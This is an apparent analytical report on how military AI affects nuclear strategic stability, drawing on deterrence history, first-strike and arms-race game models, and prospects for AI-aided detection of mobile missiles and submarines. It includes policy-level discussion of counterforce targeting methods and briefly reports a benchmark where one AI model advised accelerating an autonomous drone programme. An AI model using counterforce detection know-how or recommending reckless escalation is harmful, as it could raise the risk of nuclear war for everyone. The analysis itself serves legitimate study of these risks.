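# Incentives that could be changed to enhance strategic stability in an AI-enabled military environment

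## What is strategic stability, and what makes an AI posture destabilising?

Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to race for an advantage that would make first use worthwhile. American analysts developed the idea in the 1950s, when they realised that a surprise attack might destroy their country's bombers on the ground and leave little to retaliate with. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived this worry. Armed forces already use machine-learning software, which finds patterns in data, to analyse intelligence and plan operations. The same techniques might help to find a rival's hidden missiles, or change how long a leader has to judge whether an alarm is real.

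A state's military posture consists of the forces it deploys, how ready they are, and who or what may order their use. Software can change a posture without any change in the number of weapons. For example, an air force that lets a program decide which radar tracks are missiles has changed its posture, but an outsider counting its aircraft would see no difference.

### Surprise attack and the second strike

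Two books published in 1946 took opposite views of what atomic bombs were for, according to Michael Gerson's chapter in Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013). Bernard Brodie thought the bombs mainly threatened cities, and that the ability to retaliate in kind would prevent war. William Borden thought nuclear war was almost inevitable and expected each side to target the other's atomic forces, since a country that had lost its bombers could not hit back. Borden was describing counterforce, which means attacking an enemy's weapons and command systems to limit its ability to retaliate. This prospect alarmed Washington even though the United States had 428 atomic weapons in 1951 and the Soviet Union had 25. Official studies of the period kept warning that a Soviet surprise attack might be decisive.

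Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, rather than on how many weapons a country has before the attack. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) tested a journalist's claim that only a madman would attack a country with ten hydrogen bombs, even if the attacker had ten thousand missiles. He assumed that the country's ten bombers were at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything short of being inside the bomb crater, and still put the chance of one surviving at about one in a million.

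Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. The force must (1) operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents or false alarms, (2) survive the attack, (3) make and communicate the decision to retaliate, (4) reach enemy territory, (5) get through the air defences, and (6) destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. Military AI matters most for the first three.

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling examined how a small initial chance of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect. One government fears an attack. Its rival knows this and fears that the first government will strike out of fear, which gives the first government more reason to be afraid. Schelling wanted to know whether this could happen between two perfectly rational players, without a madman or a blunder to set it off.

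Schelling recalled in his foreword to Colby and Gerson's volume that the word "stable" came from physics, where a stable equilibrium recovers when something disturbs it. The United States sought stability by making its retaliatory forces hard to destroy. It kept some bombers in the air, gave up missiles that could take longer to fuel than a Soviet missile took to arrive, and turned to hardened silos and submarines. It also wanted the Soviet forces to be safe from attack. When senators asked Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, why he welcomed an enemy arsenal that America could not destroy, he answered that Moscow would not think of attacking unless it feared a preemptive attack (made because the enemy is believed to be about to attack) or a preventive attack (made because the enemy is expected to become too strong later).

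### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

People have since broadened the term considerably. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, reports three senses noted by Edward Warner, an American arms-control negotiator. In the narrowest, neither side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up its nuclear force (arms-race stability). A broader sense is the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and the broadest is peaceful relations generally.

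Acton's own definition is narrower than all of these. He calls a deterrence relationship stable if neither party has, or thinks it has, an incentive to change its force posture out of concern that the other might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. On this view, crisis stability and arms-race stability concern the same fear over different periods of time. Within minutes or days, a state might fire its weapons or raise their alert level. China's defence minister ordered a nuclear alert in October 1969 because he expected a Soviet strike. Over months, a state might move existing weapons, as Nikita Khrushchev did when he sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly because he had learned that the United States had studied a first-strike plan. Over years, it might build more weapons, which its rival may then interpret as preparation for an attack.

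Acton's definition leaves out one motive that matters for military AI. A government that believes its software has located every launcher its rival owns might consider striking first out of confidence, even with no fear of being struck. Acton's definition would cover the rival's frightened response but not the first government's temptation to strike. The definition at the start of this section covers both, and still excludes the many disputes unrelated to the vulnerability of nuclear forces.

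Critics have long objected that wars begin for political reasons and that the design of arsenals matters very little. Wohlstetter himself later took a similar view. In 1988 he and Stephen Prowse rejected the concept of strategic stability because it seemed to trace war to a mistaken fear of attack. Acton agrees that wars have political causes, but says that advocates of stability never claimed otherwise. They argue that if relations break down, for whatever reason, it is better that neither side feels pressure to fire first. He also thinks this pressure is more likely to lead to a limited nuclear strike, meant to scare the opponent into backing down, than to the huge disarming attack of Cold War models. That seems right, and it means that a state can make a crisis more dangerous even if it is far from being able to disarm its opponent.

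Rival states do not all mean the same thing by "strategic stability". In the last stage of the START I negotiations, Washington and Moscow promised agreements that would remove incentives for a first strike, and Troitskiy (2021) praises the clarity of that definition. Russian officials have since used the term much more loosely, by Acton's account, and many Chinese writers doubt that a concept built on balance and symmetry fits two countries of such unequal strength. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, finds a similar difference over deterrence. Russian "strategic deterrence" combines military and non-military pressure in both peace and war. If a state builds software around its own idea of a warning signal, that software may misread a rival that signals differently.

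### Warning, command and the shortage of time

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of people, sensors, computers and links used to warn, order and restrain nuclear forces. The US Air Force alone owns more than a hundred NC3 systems, according to Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). The best-known failure in such a network happened in 1983, when the Soviet Oko early-warning system showed American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, judged that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction instead of an attack.

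Petrov's judgement mattered so much because of launch on warning, a posture of firing when sensors report an attack, before the warheads land. The Soviet Union had developed this option from the early 1970s. It protects missiles that would otherwise be destroyed in their silos, but it may leave leaders only minutes to tell an attack from a fault.

Pre-delegation means giving lower commanders or a machine advance authority to use weapons, in case the leaders die or lose contact before they can give an order. The standard example is Perimeter, a Soviet system that the political scientist Michael Horowitz describes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. In most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order. Specialists still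 disagree about how it worked and whether Moscow ever fully deployed it.

Both postures compensate for a weak second-strike capability. A government that trusts its submarines to survive an attack can wait to see whether the warheads land before it decides how to respond.

### Incentives, accidents and misperceptions

An incentive is what a government, an armed service or a firm gains or loses by one choice compared with another. Their incentives can differ. A government may be safer if a warning system spends two more years in testing, while the service that runs it would lose money to a rival programme and the supplier would lose a contract. Analysts can show the incentives of two governments in a crisis as a table of payoffs, with one entry for each pair of choices.

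Nuclear war can also begin without such a choice. Zatsepina distinguishes three types of escalation. In deliberate escalation, a state knowingly crosses a threshold because it thinks doing so serves its interests. Accidental escalation results from a malfunction or another unplanned event. Inadvertent escalation begins with an intentional act that the other side mistakes for something worse than was intended.

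Incentives bear most directly on the deliberate kind, but they also affect how likely the other two are. The Soviet Union gained nothing from Oko's false alarm in 1983, but fear of losing its missiles gave it a reason to keep them ready to fire at short notice, which is what makes a false alarm so dangerous. Better sensors would have made the error less likely, and it would have been less dangerous if Soviet forces could have afforded to wait before firing.

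### Four kinds of destabilising AI posture

Many of the questions that follow appear in the *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative Research Agenda*, a list for analysts from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS asked whether AI would tempt states to strike first in a crisis, make aggression more or less costly, or make it harder for policymakers to limit a conflict. It also asked how likely a "race to the bottom" in safety is, what incentives rivals have to cooperate, and which harms a state can avoid by acting alone. Four kinds of posture account for most of the danger behind these questions.

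Some AI-enabled forces threaten a rival's nuclear deterrent. Missiles on trucks and submarines at sea survive because the enemy does not know where they are, but drones, undersea sensors and software that merges their data might reveal them. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, counts this among the most destabilising uses of AI, because a state that doubts it could retaliate after an attack has more reason to strike early. Horowitz points out that an attacker would have to track every launcher at once, pass on the locations and hit them all before they moved, and that the small underwater vehicles that might follow submarines have little power and poor communications. But even if the rival thinks the tracking is imperfect, it may doubt its forces enough to put them on higher alert.

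Other postures hand escalation decisions to machines. Perimeter is the older example, and a program that starts a retaliatory launch unless somebody stops it would be an extreme new one. Milder versions deserve as much attention. A commander may keep the formal right to refuse the use of force but lack the time or information to exercise it, and then there is no human control in any useful sense. Horowitz expects states to be most tempted to delegate these decisions when they have least confidence in their second strike.

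Unreliable systems are dangerous even when the government using them wants only safety. Developers don't have enough real nuclear attacks to train a warning program on, so they must use simulated ones, and an enemy may learn to fool the program. Its operators may not notice because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against one's own better evidence. In experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, which Horowitz cites, participants who monitored a task with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse than participants without one. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its advice when other, fully valid indicators contradicted it. With such an aid, Petrov might have reported the alarm to his superiors as a real attack.

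The last kind of destabilising posture is secret or unrestrained racing. Each government fears falling behind and cannot see what the other has built, so it prepares for the worst. Shanahan points out that the perception that a state is putting AI into nuclear command could be destabilising even if it is false. A state therefore hurts itself if it keeps its own restraint secret.

One programme can fall into several of these categories. A submarine-tracking network that a navy rushes into service in secret threatens a deterrent, may report false contacts, and encourages other states to copy it.

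### When the same tool steadies a crisis

The software itself is not inherently destabilising, and it could give leaders more time to decide. Suppose that warheads arrive 25 minutes after launch, that officers need 10 minutes to confirm an alarm, and that a launch order takes 5 minutes to carry out. The leader then has 10 minutes to decide. If a program confirms the alarm in 4 minutes instead, the leader has 16. Horowitz makes the general point that recognising a launch faster could allow more time for deliberate thought and ease the pressure for a hasty strike on a false warning.

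The extra minutes help only if the posture reserves them for the leader's decision, since an armed force could instead use them to fire sooner. A leader who does not need to launch before impact gains less from the program, because the decision can wait.

Uncrewed aircraft or submarines that stay out for months might similarly give a country with few weapons a more reliable second strike, but nobody on board could make a judgement in a crisis. AI could also help to verify arms agreements and keep warheads safe, which Shanahan counts as stabilising uses. Zatsepina is sceptical of all these benefits, arguing that they depend on transparent software, agreed protocols and mutual trust, which nuclear rivals largely lack. Her objection is strong against joint uses such as verification, but weaker against a state improving its own warning system while keeping its people in charge, because that doesn't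 require anyone else's trust.

### Military AI and nuclear arms control in late 2026

Most military AI still has little to do with nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, June 2026) reported that the Pentagon was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and that it had used AI for intelligence and planning in its operations in Iran. Nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat", though work on some continued, including the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

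By contrast, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), a September editorial from the Arms Control Association, describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to bring AI into nuclear command and control as well as conventional systems. A year earlier, Shanahan had found no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3. Yet he also quoted the head of US Strategic Command, who told senators in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" under human authority. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as "AI in nuclear command". The term covers both software that guards a network and software that ranks a president's options, but only the second bears closely on the president's decision. For the United States, Scharre and Depp's account of priorities seems the safer guide. There is much less public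 evidence about Russia and China.

The indirect route is easier to establish. Shanahan thinks AI will almost certainly enter the intelligence and conventional systems around the nuclear ones, where it may shape leaders' beliefs without their knowledge. Conventional operations can also physically affect nuclear forces. In May 2025, India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear-related roles, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearly assessment, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Both countries then took steps to avoid escalation.

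New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked, but no successor to the treaty came of it. *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026) records that President Trump had turned down President Putin's offer to keep respecting the treaty's central limits, and that by December neither Russia nor China was negotiating with Washington.

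The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026) sets no limit on any weapon and does not mention AI. It adds nothing to the November 2024 agreement between China and the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the other two countries (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

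The number of nuclear warheads available for use is growing again. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of them were in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year before. Some 4,012 were deployed on missiles and aircraft, and SIPRI estimates that between 2,100 and 2,200 of those were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. China has around 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country. Even if it passes 1,000 by 2030, it will have only about a quarter of what Russia or the United States now holds. American advocates of a build-up nevertheless cite China's new missiles as the reason to put more warheads on existing launchers and bring empty ones back into use.

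## How can the incentives to strike first and to race be modelled?

Analysts usually model a nuclear crisis as a game between two governments, where each can attack or wait and the outcome for each depends on what both do. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, which reprints his 1958 paper on surprise attack, Schelling (1980) compared the problem to meeting an armed burglar downstairs at night. The householder and the burglar would both prefer that the burglar just leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Analysts use similar games to model arms races, where each side can rush a weapon into service or take the time to make it safe.

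### A threshold for striking first

Take a government that thinks its rival may be about to attack, and let p be the probability it gives to this. If the rival really is about to attack, striking first leaves the government better off than being struck, by an amount a. If the rival would have waited, striking first starts a needless war and leaves the government worse off by an amount f. On average, striking pays when

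p × a > (1 − p) × f

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (f + a) > f. The government therefore does better by striking once p passes the threshold

p* = f / (f + a)

With f = 40 and a = 20, the threshold is 40/60, or 0.67, so the government should wait unless it thinks an attack is more than twice as likely as not. The numbers are illustrative, and their units don't matter because the threshold depends only on the ratio of f to a.

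Suppose the government acquires better counterforce, such as software that locates most of its rival's mobile missiles. A needless war would do it less harm, since fewer missiles would be left to retaliate, and striking first would save more of its own cities and forces. If f falls to 10 and a rises to 40, the threshold drops to 0.20. An alarm with a one-in-four chance of being real would then justify an attack.

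Survivable forces have the opposite effect. If the rival's submarines are sure to retaliate, and the government's own forces can withstand a first strike, f might be 70 and a only 5. The threshold is then 0.93, so the government can wait through almost any warning.

A country that protects its missiles can raise both sides' thresholds. It has less to lose by waiting, so its a falls. Its rival would destroy less by striking first and suffer more retaliation, so the rival's a falls and f rises. Schelling wrote that if the other side may strike first, 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 per cent chance of survival.

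If f falls to zero, so does the threshold. The government would then lose nothing by attacking a rival it knew to be peaceful, and no reassurance about the rival's intentions could make waiting safer than attacking.

Schelling derived the same test using different symbols. In his main example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and being surprised −0.5. A side does 0.5 worse by attacking a rival that would have waited, and also 0.5 worse by waiting when the rival attacks, so the threshold is 0.5.

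### How one side's fear raises the other's

Schelling found no "multiplier" of fear between two governments that calculate coolly and know the same facts. He gave each side a fixed chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or accident. The risk of war then either stayed at the level set by those chances or became a certainty. When the chance was 20 per cent on each side, both chose to wait. When it was 80 per cent on each side, both attacked at once. If only one side had an 80 per cent chance, the calmer side attacked in self-defence, and the more dangerous side, expecting this, attacked too.

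Fear does grow step by step if a government's likelihood of attacking rises automatically with the danger, rather than by deliberate choice. Nervous leaders may behave like this, as may a divided cabinet in which more ministers vote for war as the danger seems to grow. The version most relevant to AI involves a warning system that makes mistakes. It may miss a real bomber or mistake a seagull for one, and with a given technology, making one error rarer makes the other more common. A frightened government will accept more false alarms to avoid missing a real attack. This gives its rival more reason to fear an attack by mistake, so the rival adjusts its own system to accept more false alarms too.

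Suppose each side starts with a 5 per cent chance of attacking by mistake, and each percentage point of risk from its rival adds half a point to that chance. The risk on each side rises from 5 per cent to 7.5, then 8.75, and settles at 10. If each point adds 0.8 of a point instead, the risk settles at 25 per cent. That is above the 20 per cent threshold in the counterforce example, so governments with those payoffs would attack deliberately before the risk reached 25 per cent. If each point adds a full point or more, the risk never settles. Fast automated warning could push a crisis in this direction if armed forces set the software to react to weaker signals as tension rises.

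Both sides could reduce the danger by making their warning systems less sensitive, but neither can check that the other has done so, because the setting depends partly on how long officers will wait to be sure, which no inspector can see. Schelling therefore preferred changes that the rival could observe. A state might visibly give up some of its ability to achieve surprise, or the richer side might pay to improve the poorer side's warning system. He compared this to two distrustful partners who put separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. Schelling also warned that some technical improvements to warning systems could lead states to choose settings that produce more false alarms.

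### The security dilemma

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. For example, a navy might buy underwater drones to protect its missile submarines. A rival navy sees that the drones could also follow its own submarines, and responds. Both have spent money and feel more threatened, though neither wanted an advantage.

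Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that software makes the second condition hard to avoid. The civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors could tell them apart only by looking into a state's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies agree to make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for instance through distinct hardware.

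### Stag hunt, prisoner's dilemma and chicken

Three standard games differ in how each side ranks the four possible outcomes. In the table, "acting" means attacking, racing or refusing to back down, depending on the situation.

| Game | Each side's ranking, from best to worst | Signs of f and a | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Both hold back; act alone; both act; hold back alone | Both positive | Evidence that the rival will hold back |
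| Prisoner's dilemma | Act alone; both hold back; both act; hold back alone | f negative, a positive | Inspections and penalties that make acting alone unprofitable |
| Chicken | Act alone; both hold back; hold back alone; both act | Both negative | Ways to back down without humiliation, and fewer irreversible commitments |

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, and each may leave to chase a hare if he expects the other to leave. The burglar problem has the same structure. Nobody wants to act alone, so the threshold formula applies directly, and anything that lowers p helps.

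In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by accusing the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they kept quiet than if they accused each other. A government in this position would gain by abandoning restraint even if it were certain of its rival's restraint, so trust doesn't solve the problem.

In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. Driving straight on is the better choice only if the rival is likely to swerve, so each driver is tempted to show that they can't swerve themselves. A military that handed a launch decision to a machine it could not recall would be like a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window. This might force the rival to yield, but if both militaries did it, neither could back down to avoid a conflict.

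*GT-HarmBench* (2026) tests how AI models behave in such games. It treats races for new capabilities as the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship as chicken, and the adoption of safe practices as the stag hunt. In one scenario, a model advises a defence minister who is negotiating limits on autonomous strike drones. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate the programme, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits.

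Governments can make a crisis worse if they misjudge which game they are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance alone invites the other side to cheat. In a stag hunt, threats raise p, even though a clear sign of restraint might have ended the crisis.

### When rivals trade safety for speed

In the games so far, each player chooses between two actions, but developers can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

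A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Let n be the number of teams. By cutting its safety by a small amount ε, a team raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s × e/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses

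s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. Greater enmity and more rivals both reduce safety. A higher μ increases it, because skill then counts for more in the race and skipping precautions for less.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

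| Rivals | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. When all capabilities are public, a leader with a small lead cuts precautions to stay in front. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, so the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak. Secrecy is therefore safer than openness in the last row of the table, where enmity and μ are both high, but less safe in the second row, where enmity is lower. Adding rivals usually makes the race more dangerous, except when information is private and μ is high, because a larger field is more likely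 to contain a team strong enough to be careful and still win.

### Luck, laggards and shared accidents

In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, the team with the highest score is certain to win. Real research involves luck, so *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the weaker side a chance of winning and adds a parameter, m, for how decisive a lead is. If one state leads by 0.1, its chance of winning is 55 per cent when m is 2 and 88 per cent when m is 20. Races are generally more dangerous when m is high, because giving up a little safety then greatly increases the chance of winning.

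This changes the advice on whether states should keep their capabilities secret. Two states compete less if they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but cut corners to win if they learn that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead is very decisive. In one illustration, with enmity at 0.9, the changeover came at about m = 6.

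Two Cold War cases illustrate the model. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 the United States had more than a thousand. Accurate information might have prevented much of this build-up. In the case of Sputnik, however, accurate information sped up the race. The Soviet Union openly showed that it was slightly ahead, and the United States accelerated a satellite programme that it had neglected. Both cases fit the model well, but they were chosen to illustrate it, so they don't test it.

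Another of their results is more relevant to nuclear forces because it drops the assumption, made by Armstrong and his co-authors, that only the winner's safety matters. In a nuclear rivalry both sides put systems into service, and a false alarm from either could start a war. When the loser's precautions also affect the risk, both sides take fewer of them, because each side's care partly benefits its rival. Suppose enmity is 0.9, winner and loser affect the risk equally, and neither side knows its own or its rival's capability. Each side's safety effort then falls to 55 per cent of what it would be if only the winner's precautions mattered, unless it was already at its maximum.

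*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that gain knowledge over time and can wait until they understand a technology better before using it. Under moderate enmity, or if the laggard is very weak, the laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Under high enmity, a laggard that is not far behind will take the risk, so the danger to both states may fall once it catches up. Making a technology safer can also increase the overall risk. Suppose two armed forces use a basic system with a 5 per cent risk of disaster because the advanced one carries a 30 per cent risk. If engineers reduce the advanced system's risk to 15 per cent, both forces may switch to it and triple their risk.

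### Is it rational to race?

These models assume that each side wants to win. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every cognitive task. The paper begins with the view of those who favour racing, in which the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

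Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then change two of these payoffs. The payoff for a mutual race falls to 1, because speed increases several independent dangers, including loss of control, preventive war and nuclear instability. The payoff for racing alone falls to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate everyone else, since rivals could steal its models, sabotage its data centres or stay close enough behind to resist. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

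That conclusion is weaker than it looks. With the new numbers, racing gives the same result as restraint if the rival holds back (3 against 3) and a better one if the rival races (1 against 0). In the threshold formula, f is 0 and a is 1, so the threshold is zero and any suspicion that the rival will race makes racing the better choice. If racing alone were worth 2, the threshold would be 0.5. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, and the two philosophers say that some of the dangers may be worse than a rival's victory, which would strengthen their case. They also argue that racing makes a rival more likely to race, so p depends partly on the state's own choice. I find this the more convincing part of the argument, because it holds whichever numbers one chooses.

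Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, asked how harmful a loss of control over superintelligent AI would have to be before two states preferred to pause. They assumed that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Both states race if they think the harm would be low, and both pause if they think it would be very high. Between these extremes, the states may face a stag hunt, in which each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. Alternatively, the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it. Reducing the benefit of winning makes a joint pause easier to sustain.

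Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. If a race is already under way and a disaster would harm both sides equally, the harm appears in both sides' payoffs and cancels out when each decides whether to deploy first, so making the disaster worse deters neither side. Tan proposes making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the harm, and sharing the winner's gains.

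The disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether restraint can prevent the disaster. In Tan's model, the rival accelerates regardless, so a state that waits still faces it. In the model from Roussel's group, both sides can avoid it by pausing. A nuclear first strike is closer to the second case, because the attack provokes the retaliation, and the harm from that retaliation stays in f. Fear of catastrophe can therefore deter an attack even where it fails to slow a race to deploy.

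In newer models, developers can change speed over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms race or pause while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the firms are level and not too far beyond what is safe, both can pause. If they have gone too far, both race. Even if safety research moves almost as fast as the fastest possible development, both firms could still race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh with the same set-up. In that model, a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing, and hidden capabilities make joint pacing harder to sustain. Secrecy may therefore discourage a sprint between close rivals while making a lasting agreement between them more difficult.

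### What a policy can change

Each quantity in these models suggests something a government could try to alter:

- The believed chance of attack (p) falls when a rival can see for itself that no attack is coming.
- The costs of the two mistakes (f and a) depend mainly on how well each side's forces and command systems would survive.
- The response to danger depends on alarm settings, alert rules and how long leaders have before they must decide.
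- Enmity, and the size of the prize, fall if the loser of a race can expect to share the gains and keep its independence. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which a leader shares other discoveries with a laggard that gives up one dangerous technology.
- The reward for skipping precautions shrinks if a force cannot field a system until it has passed its tests.
- The number of rivals falls when allies merge their programmes.
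- Governments can choose what to reveal and what to conceal.

Some measures affect several of these at once. A state that publishes the performance of its submarine-tracking software may discourage a weak competitor from racing, but it also tells its rival that submarines are less safe than they seemed.

### Objections to the models

Governments do not calculate as single minds, as Schelling himself insisted. A decision made quickly in a crisis may depend on who is in the room, which studies are finished, and how forcefully one adviser argues. An officer with delegated authority may not decide as the president would have. Schelling concluded that no government has a firm plan for every contingency, and that some risk of war remains even if its leaders are sensible. The threshold still describes the pressure on these people but can't predict what they will do.

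Nobody knows the payoffs either. If a is 20, the threshold is 0.33 when f is 10 and 0.67 when f is 40, and no peacetime experiment can show which value of f is correct. Leaders may also be mistaken. Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that fear of a disarming strike could lead a state to attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. The models are therefore better for predicting the direction of a change's effect than for estimating the chance of war. Even the direction may depend on an assumption, as it does in Tan's result.

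Information is the hardest quantity to give advice about. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the main danger is a long period in which states cannot tell what their rivals have, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed is the danger, because competitors are already cutting corners. The race models give Kreps some support when rivals are far apart, but less when they are close and a small lead could decide the outcome. States can avoid part of this difficulty by distinguishing between kinds of information. Evidence that missiles are not on alert lowers p without revealing how good anyone's software is, whereas a demonstration of new software may start a sprint, which openness was supposed to prevent.

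## Does AI make it pay to attack first?

AI could tempt a government to attack first, either in a crisis or in peacetime. In a crisis, leaders who believe their software has located a rival's missiles may think a preemptive attack would spare their own cities. How strong that temptation is depends mostly on sensors, weapons and the physics of detecting submarines. In peacetime, a government may consider a preventive attack because it expects a rival to gain an unbeatable lead from AI, an expectation based on beliefs about AI systems that nobody has built yet.

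According to Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), a state trying to disarm a nuclear-armed rival would have only minutes to stop it from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and shoot down whatever it still managed to fire. The state would also have to overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks these tasks have been too expensive rather than impossible, and that AI could make them affordable by the mid-2030s. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace considered similar tasks in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), and concluded that deterrence would probably survive.

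### Finding launchers and submarines

AI is well suited to finding missiles carried on trucks. Winter-Levy points out that the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review, and that China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives engineers pictures to train software on. In most published models, an attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, so software that shrinks this area reduces the number of warheads needed, even if it can't find the launcher's exact position.

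Crews still have simple ways to hide, though, such as parking under bridges, hanging netting over roads and sending out decoy trucks. Darkness and cloud used to help them too, but the radar satellites that Pimpale expects can see through both. Even so, one radar mode detects only moving targets and another has a narrow field of view, according to a sample application in the Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021). In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) concluded that China's DF-31 missiles might not survive an attack because the American arsenal was so large, but doubted that a proposed American radar system could follow them continuously once China took countermeasures.

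Submarines are much harder to find. Seawater blocks radar, and low-frequency sound travels far but arrives distorted and mixed with shipping noise. Pimpale proposes radar satellites to spot the faint wake of a moving submarine, laser satellites that could see down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones to follow whatever the satellites find. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) add magnetic sensors as another way to find submarines. AI is starting to help scientists look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, though nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. Such materials would make it more practical to deploy magnetic sensors sensitive enough to detect a metal hull.

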